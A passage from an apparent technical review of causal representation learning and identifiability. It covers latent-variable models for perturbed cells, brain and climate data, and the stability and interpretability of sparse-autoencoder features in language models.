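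PerturbedVAE divides the code into a background block and a block that responds to perturbations. A penalty pushes the background codes of perturbed and unperturbed cells together. In simulations, this raised the R² for the background block from 0.66 to 0.97 and the MCC for the responsive variables from 0.81 to 0.86. The accompanying theorem requires the two background codes to be equal. But in real data, perturbed cells are paired at random with different, unperturbed cells, so exact equality would force every cell to have the same background code. The theorem also assumes a linear model with normal noises, and it assumes that there are conditions in which the effects of a variable's parents vanish. It thus appears to share the gap in the weight-variant theorems, where rotated causal variables fit equally well.

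It is also unclear what the latent variables stand for. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) argues that those in earlier models cannot be matched to known biological processes, and ties its own to pathways instead. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, this pathway-based model had a root mean squared error of about 0.85 on double perturbations, against 0.61 for the original model of Zhang and colleagues. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* reports that modeling change over time improves generalization to unseen perturbations, which is again a test of prediction.

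### Brain scans and climate records

A test on brain scans applies artificial mixing to a real causal system, the reverse of the light tunnel, where the causal model was artificial and the mixing was real. *Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models Through the Lens of Change* (2023) follows the weight-variant work in using recordings from six regions in and around the hippocampus of one resting person on 84 consecutive days, with each day treated as a separate condition. The experiment takes the six measured signals as the causal variables, passes them through a random nonlinear function, and gives the method only the output.

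The outcome suggests that normal noises and mostly linear effects suit these signals best. Because the original signals are available for comparison, the experiment can show whether a method tolerates realistic causal variables, but not whether it could unmix a real scan. The weight-variant theorem also requires a condition in which the regions do not affect one another, and it is hard to see which of the 84 days would qualify. *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* acknowledges that without the true variables it is difficult to tell whether partial identification has succeeded, and suggests judging the code by how well it predicts and how stable it is in new environments.

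Climate scientists have a similar problem. They measure sea-surface temperature at many locations but want to study phenomena, such as El Niño, that affect large areas. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) assumes that each measurement depends on only one latent variable, so each latent variable corresponds to a zone with similar weather. The paper calls this assumption strong. Like additive decoders, the assumption suits causal variables better than noises.

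In *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024) trained models on pairs of temperature records from the same latitude, so that the shared part of the code should describe the effect of latitude. The models could use this part to predict whether a place was tropical, temperate or polar. This shows that the shared part contains information about latitude, but not that it isolates latitude.

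*Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025) estimates latent variables and the arrows between measured variables. It tests its theory on synthetic data and compares its results on real data with known physical phenomena. The synthetic tests can reveal estimation errors when the assumptions hold, but agreement with known physics does not show that the latent variables are unique.

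### Scoring a code with incomplete knowledge

If the causal variables are labeled, the T-MEX score proposed by Yao and colleagues can test more than whether a code predicts them. For each code entry and each causal variable, a statistical test checks whether the entry still depends on that variable when all the other causal variables are fixed. The score is the number of test results that differ from the expected pattern, so lower is better.

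In the two-variable model, an entry equal to S₁ predicts S₂ with an R² of 0.8, but it passes because it does not depend on S₂ once S₁ is fixed. The expected pattern can also describe a noise code, whose first entry should depend only on S₁ and whose second, S₂ − 2S₁, should depend on both variables. The 45-degree rotation of the noises fails because each of its entries depends on both variables.

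In simulations, Yao and colleagues mixed two other variables into a good code. The code still predicted its target with an R² of 0.94, but its T-MEX score rose from 0.12 to 2.00, and estimates of a causal effect that used the code became biased.

Yao and colleagues also used the T-MEX score on ISTAnt, a set of videos from a randomized experiment on ants. Biologists exposed some groups of three ants to a treatment to see how it affected grooming. A network can classify most frames correctly and still bias the estimated effect if its mistakes depend on the treatment. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 models and examined those with accuracy above 80%. Models with a score of 0 estimated the treatment effect more accurately than those with a score of 1 (p = 0.0047). This evaluation used human labels for grooming, so it supports the score but does not test whether a method can find unlabelled causal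 variables.

Most scores also become unreliable when the code has the wrong number of entries. Joshi and colleagues show that extra entries can raise the MCC of a code that mixes the factors and lower the DCI disentanglement score of a code that separates them. Both errors are likely in practice because users rarely know how many latent variables there are.

There may be no single right number. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code with two entries can keep all the information, but existing scores treat the other two quantities as missing. If independent outside sources set the temperature and the current, a noise code needs exactly two entries, however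 many of the circuit's quantities one names.

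## Have these ideas made learned features easier to interpret?

Interpreting a learned feature means saying what it stands for, usually after looking at the inputs that make it large. We learn about the data from this description only if other codes that fit equally well contain the same feature. For example, a researcher could find a plausible name for R₁, one of the rotated noises from the two-variable model, and confirm the name on new cases. The next training run might still produce a code without R₁.

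*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code in which one entry tracks speech and another tracks music. If the code is not identified, an equally good solution may blend speech and music in both entries, so the labels "speech" and "music" describe one solution rather than the recordings.

### Why identification is not enough

An identified code can still be distorted nonlinearly, with an entry equal to U₂³ instead of U₂, for example. Such an entry still puts the cases in the right order, and someone who looks at the extreme cases can name it. But equal steps in the entry no longer correspond to equal steps in U₂. U₂ rises by 1 when U₂³ goes from 0 to 1, but by only about 0.26 when U₂³ goes from 1 to 2.

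The code may also match no human concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that if every change in a dataset affects both the sentiment and the topic of a text, a method can identify only the combination of the two. People may have no word for such a combination, and they tend to see familiar concepts even in arbitrary clusters. A code made of noises is harder still to interpret, because each entry represents only the part of a variable that its causes don't explain.

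How much identification is needed depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identification up to an affine map is enough for binary classification. In the two-variable model, for example, S is a linear function of U, so a linear classifier does equally well with either code. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, may need only the right group of entries. Editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual entries.

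### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work on interpreting learned features concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so an activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. Many researchers think models store more concepts than an activation vector has entries, which can work if only a few concepts are active at once.

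A sparse autoencoder (no relation of the structural autoencoder) tries to find these directions:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector, and z is the code, which is usually much longer than h. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. A common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, often with an added penalty on the size of the code. Researchers then describe each feature based on the texts that activate it, often using another language model to write the descriptions.

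Sparsity replaces the independence assumption of ICA, so we can again ask whether the code is identifiable, this time from sparsity. Suppose first that we know the directions. The spark of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), if the spark is greater than 2m, each vector has at most one code with m nonzero entries. In the plane, the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 have a spark of 3, so codes with one nonzero entry are unique. Codes with two are not, because (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃.

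A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which requires stronger assumptions. *Position* (2025), a position paper on feature consistency, explains that these assumptions concern both the set of directions and the process that generates the coefficients. If they hold, the data determine the directions up to permutation and scaling. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a definition of identifiability that is easier to test, which requires independent training runs on unlimited data to give approximately the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. It also describes obstacles, such as pairs of features whose directions are almost parallel or opposite.

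### Do the same features come back?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, but started from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize their similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

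They then trained seven more autoencoders on the small model. On average, about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an older design, which uses a penalty on the code instead of TopK, were more stable, so some of the instability comes from the choice of autoencoder. Earlier studies of small dictionaries with this older design had found that more than 90% of the features were shared.

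A feature with a good description may not appear in another run. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy, but its best match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Features shared by both runs did have better descriptions on average. Heap and colleagues found that even sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialized networks can yield plausible descriptions.

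Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that do not reappear in other training runs. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few were near this average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The table compares the features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%.

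| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate a feature | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Effective dimension, relative to the activation space | 0.80–0.81 | 0.59–0.65 |

Unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. They also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower frequency, and this still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing the stable ones.

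The last row of the table suggests a cause. The unstable features span fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and their subspace is similar from run to run, although the individual directions differ. This is the rotation problem again, with many more variables. Training recovers the right subspace, but the axes within it are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the subspace of the low-dimensional features but not the features themselves.

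In one remedy that needs no new theory, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized new autoencoders with the features most likely to recur. After brief training, these explained almost as much variance as ordinary autoencoders. But a stable feature may still not be a real unit of the network, since every run may share the same bias.

Different training recipes add more variation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which makes them easy to match. Deleting one lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder tested, but the damage varied by autoencoder family. In the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96–98%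 of cases, while the features of two other families were harder to replace. If the causal role of such simple features depends on the training recipe, the same is probably true of more abstract ones.

### Methods that import identifiability theory

Several groups have tried to give the features of language models a firmer theoretical basis, using ideas from nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) add an SCM to a sparse autoencoder. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive a new kind of code from how language models predict tokens. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) look for quantities that do not depend on the choice of features.

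None of the three uses exogenous noises as the code. Song and colleagues include such noises in their model, but the other two use the theory without them.

| Source | An entry of the code | Exogenous noises | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | a causal variable | estimated as residuals | the causal variables, up to permutation and scaling, and their graph |
| Liu and colleagues | the log-probability of one value of a concept | none | all the log-probabilities together, up to a linear mixture |
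| Dhor and Chen | the value of a chosen function of the activations | none | the eigenvalues of a matrix, up to their order |

Sparse shift autoencoders, also part of this line of work, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, much like the before-and-after pairs described earlier. According to Joshi and colleagues, the autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, up to permutation and scaling.

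### Relations between features over time

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token separately and has no model of how one feature affects another. Song and colleagues assume instead that the features at token t follow a linear SCM:

S_t := M S_t + Σ_τ B_τ S_{t−τ} + U_t
X_t = G S_t

X_t is the activation vector, and G is a matrix. The entries of B_τ are the effects of features from τ tokens earlier, and the entries of M are effects within the same token. The graph of M has no cycles. The noises U_t are independent of one another and across tokens.

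The encoder outputs the causal variables S_t, and the model computes the noises as what remains after subtracting the predicted effects:

U_t = S_t − M S_t − Σ_τ B_τ S_{t−τ}

Training minimizes the reconstruction error, the sum of the absolute values of the noises, and the sizes of the entries in M and B_τ. The second term amounts to assuming that the noises are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Song and colleagues chose this distribution because normally distributed noises would not rule out rotations. So the noises help to find the features, but the features that people interpret are the causal variables.

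In this linear model, the noises are easier to identify than the features. If we regress X_t on the earlier activations, the residual is G(I − M)⁻¹U_t. This is a linear mixture of independent noises, which linear ICA can separate if G is invertible and at most one noise is normal. To find S_t as well, we have to separate G from (I − M)⁻¹, since otherwise the mixing function can absorb the effects in M.

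For this step the theorem relies on sparse effects. The model chosen must have the fewest connections, and no variable can have a neighbour that is connected to all of that variable's other neighbours. These conditions identify the causal variables up to permutation and scaling. They also identify the graph if, in every pair of connected variables, the two have different causes in the past.

Another condition of the theorem is more of a problem, because it seems impossible to satisfy as stated. The distribution of the states from S_{t−1} to S_{t+1} must vary with S_{t−2} in many linearly independent ways. But the theorem is stated for effects that last one token, so S_{t−2} can influence S_t only through S_{t−1}. The derivatives that the condition requires for S_t are therefore all zero.

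In simulations with 128 to 1,024 variables, the method reached an MCC of about 0.9. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 variables, and iCITRIS could not handle more than 16. This advance in scale matters because a language model may need thousands of features.

Song and colleagues then trained the method on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, with effects lasting up to 20 tokens. Most of their examples use 3,072 features for activation vectors with 768 entries. A linear map from 3,072 values to 768 cannot be inverted without a further assumption such as sparsity, so the argument from linear ICA does not carry over directly.

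The method found links that make sense, such as one from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts and one from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. To test such links, Song and colleagues divided the coefficient of an expected link by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. This score was 19.95 for legal texts, compared with 0.54 for a regression on the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 for XML files, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails. These margins probably exaggerate the method's advantage, because it penalizes coefficients during training, which shrinks the standard deviation, and the regression apparently had no such penalty.

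The features are no easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders, at least on the benchmark SAEBench. Probing accuracy measures how well single features predict known properties of a text. Absorption occurs when a general feature, such as "starts with L", fails to activate because a more specific one, such as "lion", activates in its place, so lower absorption is better.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Probing accuracy | Absorption | Description score |
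|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, ReLU | 0.0110 | 0.656 | 0.0141 | 0.679 |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 0.0097 | 0.714 | 0.0280 | 0.682 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.674 | 0.0139 | 0.688 |

Song and colleagues expected roughly equal scores, because the benchmark does not test relations between features. It is unclear which model the last row describes, because the same four numbers appear elsewhere in the paper for a simplified version without effects over time, on another language model, Gemma-2-2B.

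The published examples also raise doubts about how interpretable the features are. The descriptions of feature 2592 include "decision", the location of a court, "research", "magazine" and "module". Unless the lists combine features from several trained models, this feature does not stand for one concept, so a causal arrow into or out of it is hard to interpret.

### Concept Component Analysis

Liu and colleagues begin with the text instead of the activations. They assume that hidden concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ, such as tense or sentiment, generate both a context x and the next token y. Each concept takes one of a few values, and the concepts may depend on one another in any way. Given the concepts, the context and the next token are independent.

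A language model predicts the next token from a vector f(x), its representation of the context, and a fixed vector g(y) for each token:

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x)ᵀ g(y) )

Comparing two tokens gives

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)ᵀ( g(y₁) − g(y₀) )

If f(x) has m entries, m such comparisons with linearly independent differences determine it completely. The iVAE's proof compares conditions in a similar way. Under two further assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that

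f(x) ≈ A · [log p(zᵢ | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log-probabilities of every value of every concept. So the representation is approximately a linear mixture of the model's beliefs about the concepts.

One of the further assumptions is that the context almost determines the concepts, which is plausible for long texts. The other is that the probabilities of the concepts are similar whichever token comes next. Liu and colleagues consider this mild because a token usually relates to few concepts. But if the probabilities were nearly identical for every token, the next token would carry almost no information about the concepts, and representing them would do little to help a model predict it.

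Concept Component Analysis is meant to undo the mixture with a linear encoder and decoder. Its sparsity penalty differs from that of a sparse autoencoder. If the context makes it 99% likely that a noun is plural, the log-probabilities are −0.01 for plural and −4.6 for singular, so the value near zero belongs to the active concept. A penalty on the raw entries would fall mainly on the inactive value. Liu and colleagues therefore penalize a function that behaves like the exponential for negative entries, so likely values count more than unlikely ones.

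The theorem does not guarantee that the method finds individual concepts. It determines f(x) only up to the unknown matrix A, and according to an appendix, A may not meet the conditions under which sparsity would make the solution unique. Every entry of a code could therefore mix all the concepts.

To test individual features, Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts, each with pairs of words that differ in just one respect. They trained a linear classifier for each concept and correlated its output with the matched feature. The table compares the version of their method that usually did best with the strongest of three sparse autoencoders.

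| Language model | Concept Component Analysis | Best sparse autoencoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.647 | 0.085 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.796 | 0.741 | 0.055 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.807 | 0.761 | 0.046 |

The advantage is consistent but shrinks as the models grow. The test also favours a linear encoder, because a sparse autoencoder sets negative values to zero while the output of a linear classifier can take both signs. If that output were a standard normal variable, a feature that matched it perfectly above zero and was zero below would have a correlation of 0.86 with it. Part of the advantage may therefore come from this cut-off and not from better concepts.

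Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the correlations were again higher overall. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the method often did better than the sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, it did better in nearly all cases. Replacing Pythia-70M's activations with the method's reconstructions also changed the model's predictions less.

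### Spectral identifiability

Dhor and Chen treat the layers of a language model as steps in time. For one token, the activation vector x_ℓ at layer ℓ and an input u_ℓ determine the vector at the next layer:

x_{ℓ+1} = F(x_ℓ, u_ℓ)

The input u_ℓ is what the attention mechanism adds from other tokens. It is not an exogenous noise in the SCM sense, although Dhor and Chen call it exogenous, because the network computes it partly from x_ℓ. In the three models they tested, the largest correlation between combinations of the two ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

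The function F is nonlinear, but suitable functions Ψ of the activations can evolve linearly:

Ψ(F(x, u)) = AΨ(x) + Bu

In a simple example without inputs, each layer halves a number x. This multiplies the function x by 0.5 and the function x² by 0.25, and these two factors are the eigenvalues of A. We can choose different axes for the same space by replacing the two functions with any two independent combinations of them, such as x + x² and x − x². This can change A but not its eigenvalues.

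Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues can be estimated up to their order, with an error that shrinks as 1/√M for M samples. The result requires that the functions be closed under F, meaning that moving to the next layer never leads outside their span, and that the inputs vary in all directions. The eigenvalues depend on both the model and the functions the researcher chooses. In the example, x and x³ would give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.125.

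The estimates became more consistent with more data in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. In the theory, the error falls as the sample size raised to the power −0.5. The measured exponents were −0.286, −0.329 and −0.506 respectively, so only the largest model reached the predicted rate.

The results for interpretation were poor. Dhor and Chen tested whether modes, the components that belong to the eigenvalues, explain a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Removing eight modes reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%. Removing eight principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, reduced it by 60%. Removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%.

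The choice of modes was not reproducible either. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most important modes on separate samples of text, the resulting subspaces had a median agreement of only 0.29. They conclude that the eigenvalues are an identifiable fingerprint of the model, "not a legible decomposition".

They also argue that sparse autoencoders are unstable because their training does not require features to be closed under F. This argument shows that the theorem does not apply to sparse autoencoders, but another theorem might still identify them. When the researchers selected the features that fire most often, sparse autoencoders violated the closure condition 2.1 to 3.4 times as strongly as functions designed to satisfy it, but they violated it less when the researchers selected the features with the greatest variance. A penalty that encourages closure made the eigenvalues 41% more consistent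 between samples at the same level of sparsity, which is useful for the fingerprint but provides little evidence about whether people can understand the features.

### Causal standards for claims about features

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state precisely which quantity a claim is about, which interventions would measure it, and which alternative explanations the evidence cannot exclude. They sort claims with Pearl's causal hierarchy, whose three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Take a model that refuses harmful requests:

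- If some activations predict refusal, one can say that refusal is readable from that layer. They might only reflect something earlier in the network that causes the refusal.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect on the prompts tested. Other parts of the network may have the same effect.
- If the model complied with a particular harmful prompt, the counterfactual question is which change would have made it refuse that prompt.

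A sparse autoencoder by itself shows only that a sparse code can reconstruct the activations. Claiming that its features are the model's unique set of concepts requires much stronger evidence. Even intervening on a feature can mislead. Joshi and colleagues cite Mueller and colleagues (2025) on how entanglement between concepts limits what changing single features can achieve.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This result depends on how one reads words such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the mismatch to the field's young vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

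Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify. In one respect, language models are easier to study than cells. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing only one activation the second time, and get a true before-and-after pair. But this pair only shows the effect of changing that activation. To find out what the model would have written if it had classified the request as harmless, the researcher also has to know how that classification is represented in the activations and which other computations to hold fixed. An SCM with exogenous noises would specify this, and Joshi and colleagues list it among the things that causal representation learning could contribute. None of the three methods above provides it for a language model.

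### Does a useful feature have to be identified?

Many researchers would say these ideas have not made learned features easier to interpret. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose judging interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. There have been such successes. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, and steering vectors can make a model refuse requests. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend seeing a sparse autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Gerasimov and colleagues' findings also support this position, because the features that fail to reappear have little effect on the model's predictions.

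Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoders fail when the data change. In their view, a theorem shows in advance which assumption to check.

The reply is strongest where the new conditions are unknown. Someone who needs a filter for a fixed kind of text can test the filter on that text and does not need a unique code. A theorem also helps little if nobody can check its assumptions, and the assumptions of the three methods above are hard to check in a real language model.

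Identification matters more when the aim is a complete list of a model's features, which some researchers hope to use to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A list from a single run would leave out many features that other runs find, including some with clear descriptions. More runs help only slowly. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the share of features unique to one run kept falling as they added seeds, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.
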